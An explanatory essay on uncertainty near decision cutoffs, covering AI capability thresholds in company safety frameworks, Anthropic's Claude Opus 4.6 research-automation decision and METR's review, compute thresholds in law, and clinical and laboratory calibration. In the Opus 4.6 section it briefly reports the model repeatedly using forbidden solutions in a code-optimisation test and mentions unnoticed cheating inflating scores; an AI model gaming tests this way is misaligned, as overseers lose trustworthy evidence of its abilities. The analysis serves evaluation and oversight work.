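A single model either crosses the cutoff or doesn't, but a developer who is unsure of its true score can calculate the probability that it does. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for a model's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and a hypothetical cutoff is set at 40 hours.

Errors in a time horizon tend to multiply the true value rather than add to it, so a reasonable assumption is that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The middle of the interval on this scale is √(8.5 × 55), or 21.6 hours. The interval covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side, which gives a standard deviation of

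(ln 55 − ln 8.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.476

The 40-hour cutoff is (ln 40 − ln 21.6) / 0.476, or about 1.29, standard deviations above the middle, so the probability that the true horizon is at least 40 hours is about 10%.

With a doubling time of 4 months, later models would raise this probability to 50% after about 3.6 months and to 90% after about 7 months, if the uncertainty stays the same. Uncertainty about one score therefore makes the date the cutoff is crossed uncertain by several months.

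The calculation treats the confidence interval as if it gave probabilities for the true horizon, which is justified only if nothing else is known about the model. It also assumes that the best estimate is in the middle of the interval, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours and the middle of its interval is 18. Using the actual estimate with a wider upper half lowers the probability that the model's horizon exceeds a 40-hour cutoff only from about 12% to 8%.

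Systematic errors matter much more. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts, so they do not include errors in the human times or the choice of curve. In the example with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, applying the same 36% correction for overestimated task lengths as for Opus 4.6 would lower the probability of a crossing from 10% to about 1%. Counting failed human attempts would instead raise it to between 22% and 31%. Both corrections are plausible, so a developer who reported only the 10% would hide most of the uncertainty.

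### When tests detect a crossing too late

The formulas so far assume that someone tests every ability that matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when the tests have gaps. They place dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 10. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects an ability, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

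The quality of the tests depends on a detection rate r. If r is constant and the true level is y, the probability that testers have not yet noticed the crossing of a cutoff y* is

e^(−r × (y − y*))

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, and their results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5. When ability is one unit past the cutoff, the better tests have a 14% chance of having missed the crossing and the weaker ones 61%. If ability rises by one unit per time step, the average delay is 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. If each step were one doubling of a time horizon and took 4 months, these delays would be 2 and 6 months.

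The tests may also become much less sensitive at higher levels, for example because nobody has had time to build harder ones. The next table gives the chance that the model reaches level 10 before testers detect the crossing.

| Range with sensitive tests | Cutoff | Missed by better tests | Missed by weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | almost never | just under 10% |
| 0 to 6 | 5 | about 10% | 40% |
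| 0 to 6 | well above 6 | over 80% | over 80% |

When testers concentrate the sensitive tests above level 6, they detect a crossing at level 5 about one step later than with even coverage, and they learn little about models approaching the cutoff. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of ability and harder ones.

Their model excludes false positives, so in it testers can detect a crossing late but never early. This is too simple for real tests. Unnoticed cheating, overestimated task lengths and the fault in METR's curve all made strong models look more capable than they were, and any of them could make the measured date of a crossing earlier.

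## Capability cutoffs in company frameworks and in law

Crossing a cutoff early or late matters because AI companies have promised to respond when their models reach certain abilities. Several laws also impose duties above a cutoff, but they base it on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to calculate than the model's abilities.

### How a trigger level works

A trigger level is a capability cutoff that commits a developer to stronger safeguards or other action once a model crosses it. Most trigger levels describe an ability in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines a level called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can do everything that a newly hired remote researcher at Anthropic would do. No single test can measure that, so Anthropic uses several steps to decide whether a model has reached the level.

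| Step | What it consisted of for AI R&D-4 |
|---|---|
| Described ability | Doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher |
| Tests that stand in for it | Programming and research tasks, and a survey of staff |
| Numerical lines | For example, a score of 0.6 on a suite of research tasks |
| Judgment | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, after an internal team has criticised the evidence |
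| Response | A security standard, and a written case that the risks from a model with harmful goals are acceptably low |

The numerical cutoffs mostly serve to rule an ability out. If a model scores below 0.6 on the research suite, Anthropic concludes that it cannot do a researcher's job. If it scores above 0.6, Anthropic concludes only that the question needs a closer look. An erroneously high score can therefore deprive the company of evidence that a model lacks the ability, while one that is too low can lead it to rule out an ability the model has. To avoid the second error, Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and uses the highest score.

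### What three companies measure

Companies are easiest to compare on one ability, automating AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the cutoff if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

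The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates faster AI progress from full automation.

| Cutoff | What it measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could do the work of all research staff | Cost within a factor of 5 |
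| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Twice the earlier pace |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by faster progress | A model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | None |
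| Google DeepMind, automation | Models could do the work of any team that improves AI algorithms | None, but at roughly comparable cost |

These numbers all describe what happens to research inside the company, not how a model scores on a test, so they depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The companies' cutoffs are also far apart. If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would pass Anthropic's acceleration cutoff by a wide margin but would not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

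### The tests for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and decided that it had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. By then, the model had passed most of the cutoffs on its automated tests.

| Test | Line | Opus 4.6 | Passed the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems from SWE-bench Verified | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 | no |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 | yes |
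| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 427× at best | yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | yes |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | yes |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 at best | yes |
| Forecasting, hard version (average squared error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | no |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.83% | no |

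The programming problems belong to a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic had already met the requirements for that checkpoint, so the result changed nothing. But it shows that some of these scores are weak evidence of which side of a cutoff a model is on. Opus 4.6 missed the line by 1.26 problems, and if the 45 problems are a sample of the work the checkpoint describes, the choice of problems alone gives the score a standard error of up to 3.4 problems.

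The suite of small research projects has the same problem. Opus 4.6 passed the suite's cutoff by 0.0124, and the previous model, Opus 4.5, passed it by 0.004. The total score is a weighted average of task scores, and tasks can earn partial credit. If one task carried a tenth of the weight, marking it 0.13 lower would put Opus 4.6 below the cutoff. The cutoff is also uncertain, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that it came from the judgment of the person who designed the suite.

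Elicitation made the largest difference on the low-level code. The model's best speedup was 190× with Anthropic's standard software and 427× with an experimental setup. Anthropic estimates that a human expert takes about 8 hours to reach a 200× speedup and about 40 hours to reach 300×. The change of software therefore moved the same model from just below the 8-hour level to well above the 40-hour level. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 4 months, the fivefold gap between 8 and 40 hours equals about 9 months of progress. However, this is a single task, and Anthropic also found that the model had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a code-optimisation test.

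Most of the results are the best of 30 attempts. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 30 is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 is 1.5 above. Counting the best attempt is reasonable when a user could also try many times and keep the best result. But a cutoff that makes sense for one attempt is too easy to reach with the best of 30, so the cutoff has to specify the number of attempts.

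Because time was short, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company thinks this posed no significant risk, because it had found no sign that the model pursued harmful goals of its own. Still, the tests were less independent of the model than a laboratory's reference sample is of the analyser it is used to check.

### A survey of 16 staff

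Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the cutoffs, the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of better software and tools would be more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic then contacted the other five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different cutoff or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

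METR reviewed this evidence at Anthropic's invitation. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) notes that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The correct result was 0 of 15.

The answer options were a larger problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability option was "<50%". If all fifteen people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown the same unanimous no. Yet Anthropic used the survey to support the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

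Anthropic's follow-up also checked for errors in only one direction. It left out the eleven people who first answered "unlikely", so any misunderstanding among them would have gone unnoticed. Similarly, a clinic that repeats only its high blood pressure readings will correct false alarms but not find missed cases. METR considers the one-sided follow-up a minor issue. It saw no sign that the follow-up put strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of what they said.

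METR had further doubts about the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that their answers would help to rule the level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trial of software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. The sample was also small. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample with no bias, up to 18% of the staff could have disagreed with them undetected (at 95% confidence). Asking more people would narrow that range but would not remove bias from the wording.

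Anthropic argues in the risk report that the risk from automated research is very low. It reasons that Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher, so the model is not close to automating all of Anthropic's research. It concludes that the model cannot automate energy or weapons research either, because AI research is the field the company understands best and treats as an early indicator for others.

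METR criticizes both steps in the argument. It thinks AI research probably is an early indicator, but says Anthropic gave no argument for this. It also argues that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without replacing everyone who works on it. If the model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

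METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. One limit of METR's review is that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

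### How the cutoff changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy behind its Opus 4.6 decision two and a half weeks after announcing that decision. The new version no longer used the entry-level researcher as a cutoff, and later versions changed the wording again.

| Version | Date | Cutoff for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, with a higher level for dramatically faster progress |
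| 3.0 | February 2026 | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier teams, such as by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in overall AI ability, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The pace must be double both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely |

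Anthropic (2026) describes the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but the two readings would have given different results for Opus 4.6. Staff who were surveyed estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. If the cutoff had referred to productivity, the median estimate would have reached it.

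Progress in overall ability is a stricter measure, because doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of progress, since experiments, for example, also need computing power. If the pace grew with the square root of researchers' output, doubling that output would make progress only 41% faster, and doubling the pace would take four times the output.

The July version includes an example to explain the doubling. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, developers would make two years of gains in one, for a yearly gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. A developer who mistakenly doubled the yearly gain to 18 would set the cutoff at a pace only 32% above normal.

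In the July version, Anthropic also settled what to do if AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the cutoff. The cutoff is meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue if the two effects keep offsetting each other. Anthropic admits that the cutoff has been hard to define.

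The cutoff applies to a ratio of two estimated speeds, so errors in either estimate affect the result. Suppose Anthropic's estimates of the current and earlier pace each have a standard error of 20%. If progress is really 1.5 times as fast as before, there is about a 15% chance of measuring at least a doubling. If it is 2.5 times as fast, there is about a 21% chance of measuring less than a doubling.

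Using the fastest earlier pace as the baseline biases the baseline upward. If three past periods had the same true pace and each estimate has a standard error of 20%, the highest of the three estimates will be about 17% too high on average. A cutoff set at twice that baseline is then about 2.3 times the true earlier pace, so the crossing comes late.

A sustained change of pace also takes time to show up in an average. If the pace of progress doubled overnight and Anthropic averaged it over the previous 12 months, the result would be only 1.5 times the old pace after six months and twice the old pace after a year. The policy allows Anthropic to act earlier, based on a forecast of a doubling rather than an observed one.

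Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The evidence had previously concerned whether a model could replace one junior employee, but now it relied on an estimate of how fast the whole company would have worked without AI. Nobody can observe that speed, so the estimate will be harder to check than a test score.

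### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, contain no test scores either. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Under Anthropic's May 2026 revision, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists worldwide who could otherwise do the work.

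When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the higher level still referred to substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme. In one test, scientists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with the model's help, and experts counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles to turning a protocol into a real virus.

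| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

No model reached the old or the new cutoff. Opus 4.5 was 1.1 failures from the old one and 3.8 from the new one, so the change left a much larger margin. Groups given more time also had fewer failures, without exception, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain the differences between models. A fixed cutoff for the number of failures doesn't account for the time allowed, whereas comparing each group with a control group given the same number of days would.

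Scores on another virology test, an influenza task, varied between models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below the 0.8 cutoff for the lower level, while two older models had scored 0.845 and 0.89. Opus 4.6 was better at biology overall, so it is unlikely to have lost this ability, and Anthropic treated its score as being at the cutoff. Anthropic already applied the safeguards for that level, so the 0.01 shortfall had no consequences.

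### Fixed lines or overall judgment

Several of these cutoffs differ from the models' scores by less than the tests' likely error, so whether a model crosses one is partly luck. Relying on judgment avoids this but makes a decision harder to prove wrong. Five of 16 people in the staff survey first answered yes, but Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would count as a crossing. It only expected that a model at the level would receive "many" of them from most parts of the company.

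The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that in several places in the August report, Anthropic essentially concedes his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. If a company can accept evidence against its conclusion without saying how much more would change that conclusion, outsiders have no way to test it.

Anthropic stopped tying its cutoffs to tests fixed in advance in October 2024, and has defended relying on judgment since then. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be much stricter than the danger requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. The results for Opus 4.6 support part of this argument. If the cutoff of 0.6 on the research suite had been binding, Anthropic would have had to declare that Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604, could do a researcher's whole job.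 Staff who worked every day with its successor, Opus 4.6, knew that even the newer model could not manage an ambiguous week-long project by itself.

But the people who make the judgment also have to deal with the consequences of a crossing, and outsiders have reason to worry when pass marks move as models approach them. Anthropic concedes that ruling out AI R&D-4 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company could keep making the judgment itself and still state beforehand which results would change its mind. For the survey, Anthropic could have promised to declare a crossing if more than a quarter of the staff put the probability above 10%. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but readers could check whether the company had kept to them.

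The consequences of crossing a cutoff have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. A scoring error near the cutoff therefore affects Anthropic's actions less than it would have under the first policy.

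### Training compute as a legal cutoff

A legal cutoff has to use a score that a regulator can check without running its own tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for all three laws, but each law applies to many developers, so a calibration error again changes how many cases fall above the cutoff.

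For a common type of language model, the number of operations is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 250 billion parameters that trains on 8 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can also multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed actually achieved. If the developer assumes a share of 40% and the true figure is 30%, the estimate is a third too high.

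The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, the true value can be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵, on either side of the cutoff. A developer can still argue that a model above the cutoff poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

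### What a 30% error does to the count

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that cutoff by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 178 and 82.

How much an error changes these counts depends on how quickly the number of models falls as the cutoff rises. Suppose the number above a cutoff c is proportional to c^(−α). If every estimate is k times the true value, the effective cutoff is c/k, and the count is multiplied by k^α. Under Kumar and Manning's forecasts, a tenfold higher cutoff leaves 82 of 178 models, so α is about 0.34. In mid-2025, far fewer models were above 10²⁶. If there had been 3 for every 30 above 10²⁵, α would have been 1.

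The next table shows the counts if all developers' estimates were off by the full tolerance in the same direction, so that the true values were all 1.3 times or all 0.7 times the estimates.

| Date and cutoff | α | Correct count | All estimates too low | All estimates too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, 10²⁵ | 1 | 30 | 23 | 43 |
| End of 2028, 10²⁵ | 0.34 | 178 | 163 | 201 |
| End of 2028, 10²⁶ | 0.34 | 82 | 75 | 92 |

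The same tolerance could have changed the count by −23% to +43% in 2025, compared with −8% to +13% in 2028. By then, most models above 10²⁵ will be far above it, so a smaller share will be close enough for an error to matter. The last row probably understates the effect, because the number of models should fall faster near the largest training runs than on average between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Developers are unlikely to all err by the full 30% in the same direction by accident. If their errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 15%, about four models in the 2025 example would be on the wrong side of the cutoff, but the total number above it would change by less than one. A shared incentive is more worrying, because a developer who can defend any figure within the tolerance has a reason to choose a low one. If all developers did so, 7 of the 30 models would escape duties the law intended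 for them.

An error in estimating compute changes when a single developer appears to reach a cutoff, as an error in capability scores does. If the compute used for the developer's largest models grows fourfold each year, an estimate that is 30% too high will reach the cutoff about 2.3 months before the actual compute does.

Kumar and Manning also examined a cutoff that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. They expect this cutoff to add 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number added each year by a fixed cutoff keeps growing. If all estimates of training compute were too high by the same factor, the moving cutoff would still cover the same models, because it would rise by that factor too.

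Even an exact count of operations measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and fewer than 10²⁵ after about 25 months. A 30% error in estimating operations is equivalent to only about three months of these efficiency gains.

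## Recalibrating, moving the cutoff or adding a margin

Someone who has to act on an imperfect score can correct the score, move the cutoff, leave a margin or test again. The choice depends mainly on what they know about the error. They need to know its size and direction to correct the score, but only an upper limit on its size to set a margin.

### Correcting the score

To recalibrate a risk score, an analyst fits the logistic recalibration model to the predicted risks and outcomes of a group of patients, with the slope fixed at 1, and adds the resulting intercept to the logit of every predicted risk. In Innsbruck, where the equation for coronary artery disease had an intercept of −1.04, this would lower a predicted risk of 30% to 13%. The average prediction would then be about right, but because the slope was 0.63, high risks would still be too high and low risks too low. To fix that,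 the analyst has to estimate the intercept and slope together.

Correcting only the intercept can make decisions worse. In the earlier equation, with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of −0.66, a predicted risk of 10% was exactly right and a predicted risk of 30% meant an actual risk of 22%. If most patients have predicted risks near 30%, correcting the intercept to fix the average lowers everyone's predicted odds by a third. Patients whose actual risk is 10% then get a predicted risk of 6.9%. A cutoff of 10%, which was exactly right before the correction, now corresponds to an actual risk of 12.9%.

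Estimating the slope too avoids this problem but makes the result less precise. In the earlier study of 2,500 patients, estimating only the intercept gave a standard error equivalent to 0.5 percentage points at a cutoff of 7.5%. Estimating the slope as well increases that error by a factor of √5, to about 1.1 points, if the cutoff is two standard deviations from the average patient on the logit scale. With little data, correcting only the intercept may therefore be more accurate, even if the slope is somewhat wrong.

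Neither correction can separate patients who have the same score but different risks. The QRISK2 software fault raised some patients' scores and lowered others', so recalibrating the scores would have improved the averages but left the wrong diagnosis codes in place.

### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a miscalibrated model without asking why it is wrong. They imagine an equation developed at Hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Researchers at Hospital B find that it is miscalibrated for their patients and recalibrate it. It was miscalibrated because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently.

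| How pathologists work | Better equation |
|---|---|
| Most hospitals work like A | The original, in most places |
| Most hospitals work like B | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | One of three versions, including a new one |
| B is about to adopt A's method | The original, even at B |

Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that automatic recalibration would probably cause outright harm in the first and last cases. They are right if other hospitals adopt the recalibrated equation. If only Hospital B uses it, recalibration helps in the first four cases, and helps in the fifth until the pathologists change their method. Their argument is therefore strongest against publishing a recalibrated equation for general use.

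Knowing the cause of a calibration error can also make local studies unnecessary. In research on prostate biopsies, a family history of prostate cancer predicted more risk in clinics than in research studies. The researchers attributed this to record-keeping, because research staff note almost any affected relative, while clinic doctors tend to note only striking cases, such as a brother with aggressive cancer at a young age. A clinic can use that finding without collecting new data. An intercept correction would change the predicted risk of every patient, including those with no family history.

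Recalibrating at every site is often impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and Swaminathan and colleagues point out that many of these units have fewer than five beds. Recalibrating by region requires deciding what counts as a region, and patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

Recalibration can also hide poor care. Suppose an equation predicts that 5% of a hospital's surgical patients will die, but 8% do because the hospital treats infections too late. If analysts recalibrate the equation, it will predict 8%, and the death rate will look normal.

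But patients need decisions during the investigation. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 10%, an error of 4 percentage points was equivalent to losing 356 true positives per 100,000 people. If a health service scores 100,000 people a year and takes six months to find the cause, the loss over that time is equivalent to about 178 true positives. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that time and data are limited, and argue that even a partial understanding of the cause can lead to a better adjustment. A health service could correct the scores provisionally, keep the original ones on record so that the error stays visible, and set a date to review the correction.

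### Moving the cutoff

For a single decision, moving the cutoff can have the same effect as recalibrating. In Russell's heart risk example, people who scored 10% had an actual risk of 6%. If the same intercept error applies to every score, raising the cutoff from 7.5% to 12.4% selects exactly the people whose actual risk is at least 7.5%.

But patients would still see inflated risks, and every other decision based on the score would need its own new cutoff. The adjusted cutoff would also be wrong once a well-calibrated equation replaced the current one, much as the old statin cutoff would have been wrong for PREVENT.

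The problem is harder when nobody knows the direction of the error. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) consider a treatment with an ordinary cutoff of 5%, which means that the benefit of a correct treatment is 19 times the harm of a needless one. A patient has a predicted risk of 4%, but the equation may be wrong by up to α in either direction. The doctor will regret not treating the patient if the equation underestimates the risk, or treating the patient if it overestimates the risk.

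They define regret as the net benefit of the best cutoff, chosen with hindsight, minus the net benefit of the cutoff actually used. They then look for the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret. When α limits the error at every score, they prove that the worst case can always be one in which everyone has the same predicted risk, v. This makes the solution easy to derive. With an ordinary cutoff t, the largest possible regrets are proportional to

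- t − (v − α) if the doctor treats and the actual risk is as low as possible
- (v + α) − t if the doctor does not treat and the actual risk is as high as possible.

These are equal when v = t, so the ordinary cutoff is still the best one. The exception occurs near 0%, because a risk cannot be negative. If v is below α, the lowest possible actual risk is 0, and the regret from treating is at most t. Setting t equal to (v + α) − t gives

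new cutoff = 2t − α

This applies when t is between α/2 and α. If t is below α/2, the doctor should treat everyone. Near 100%, the adjustment is reversed, so the new cutoff is higher than the ordinary one.

Rothblum and Yona also solve the problem when α limits only the expected calibration error, which is an average. The next table shows both solutions for an ordinary cutoff of 5%.

| α, percentage points | Cutoff if α limits the error at every score | Cutoff if α limits the average error |
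|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 5% |
| 5.2 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 4% | close to 0 |
| 8 | 2% | close to 0 |
| 10 | 0 | close to 0 |

A limit on the average error requires more caution because it allows a much larger error in a small group. But in both columns, the cutoff stays at 5% until α exceeds 5 percentage points. For a statin cutoff of 7.5%, an error of up to 7.5 points in an unknown direction would not justify changing it.

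Rothblum and Yona tested their adjusted cutoffs on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they developed the risk equation on a small share of the patients, the adjusted cutoffs increased net benefit on average. When they used more patients, adjusting with a large α reduced net benefit. Basing the adjustment on the largest error at any score also often reduced it, because that error occurred among the few high-risk patients but the adjustment changed the low cutoffs too.

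In another test, the equation left out whether patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen. It was then badly calibrated for patients who had, and at some cutoffs it did worse than treating everyone or no one. Adjusting the cutoffs with an α of 0.2 removed this harm. With that α, however, the formula for the average error prevents harm at low and high cutoffs by ignoring the score. In effect, everyone is treated if the ordinary cutoff is below about 17%, and no one is treated if it is above about 83%.

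### Leaving a margin

Laboratories and manufacturers usually leave a margin, called a guard band. If a product must not exceed a limit, they accept it only if its measured value is below the limit by at least that margin. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, explains that this helps because when a measured value lies exactly at the limit, the true value has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side.

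The width of a guard band is a multiple of the standard uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of a measurement expressed as a standard deviation. The multiple depends on the highest probability of false acceptance allowed at the edge of the guard band. That probability should depend on how much worse it is to accept a faulty product than to reject a good one, by the same argument that gives a treatment cutoff. The table lists the multiples from UKAS and the ratios of harm they imply.

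| Largest chance of false acceptance | Guard band, in standard uncertainties | How much worse a false acceptance is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | equally bad |
| 10% | 1.28 | 9 times |
| 5% | 1.64 | 19 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 999 times |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin grows more slowly than the harm of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. When a false acceptance is 999 times as bad as a false rejection, the margin has to be only 2.4 times as wide as when it is 9 times as bad.

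A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to measurement in product testing, gives the example of police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more. A driver who wanted to be 99.9% sure of staying within the limit would need the same radar to read 94 km/h or less.

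With a single measuring instrument, moving the cutoff so that fewer faulty items pass also means rejecting more good ones, and vice versa. OIML describes a factory whose ball bearings may wobble by at most 2 micrometres (µm). About 4.2% of the bearings exceed this limit, and the factory's test has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 µm. The factory wants no more than 0.1% of its bearings to be faulty ones that pass the test, so it rejects any with a reading above about 1.7 µm.

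As a result, the factory also rejects good bearings that make up 7.5% of its output. OIML mistakenly describes this figure as a share of the rejected bearings. The factory rejects nearly all the faulty bearings too, so about 11.6% of its output fails the test, and roughly two thirds of those failures are good bearings.

### Why a margin may not cover a bias

OIML assumes that laboratories have already corrected every significant bias they know about. A guard band based on the remaining uncertainty can therefore be too narrow if a bias goes unnoticed. With the guard band in place, the share of bearing output that is faulty but passes rises from 0.1% to 0.7% if the test reads 0.3 µm too low. That share would be 0.8% with no guard band and no bias, so the bias cancels nearly all of the guard band's protection.

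More careful measurement can make this problem worse. Suppose the factory averages several readings of each bearing and always sets the guard band at two standard uncertainties. The table shows the chance that a bearing with the highest acceptable reading is faulty, if we ignore what the factory knows about its usual output.

| Readings averaged | Guard band | Highest acceptable reading | Chance of a fault, no bias | Chance of a fault if readings are 0.3 µm too low |
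|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 µm | 1.50 µm | 2.3% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 µm | 1.75 µm | 2.3% | 66% |
| 25 | 0.10 µm | 1.90 µm | 2.3% | over 99.9% |

Averaging reduces the random error, so the guard band shrinks, but the bias stays the same. To cover both, the factory has to widen the guard band by the largest bias it considers plausible. Allowing for a bias of 0.3 µm would lower its acceptance limit from about 1.7 to 1.4 µm. If there were actually no bias, the factory would then needlessly reject about 18% of its output, up from 7.5%.

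*An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations* (King and Nayak, 2023) treats calibration error as additional random spread. In its example, poorer calibration increases the standard deviation of a firm's measurements by about 3%, which raises the cost of mistakes by 0.8% of the value of the firm's output. That figure is a reasonable average over many firms whose instruments err in different directions. A single firm's instrument shifts every reading the same way until the next calibration, so that firm's losses could be very different.

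### Testing again

A laboratory can also divide results into three groups instead of two. UKAS gives the example of a pressure that must not exceed 120 kilopascals (kPa). With a standard uncertainty of at most 1 kPa, a reading of up to 120 passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between leads to a new test. This middle range is often called a grey zone.

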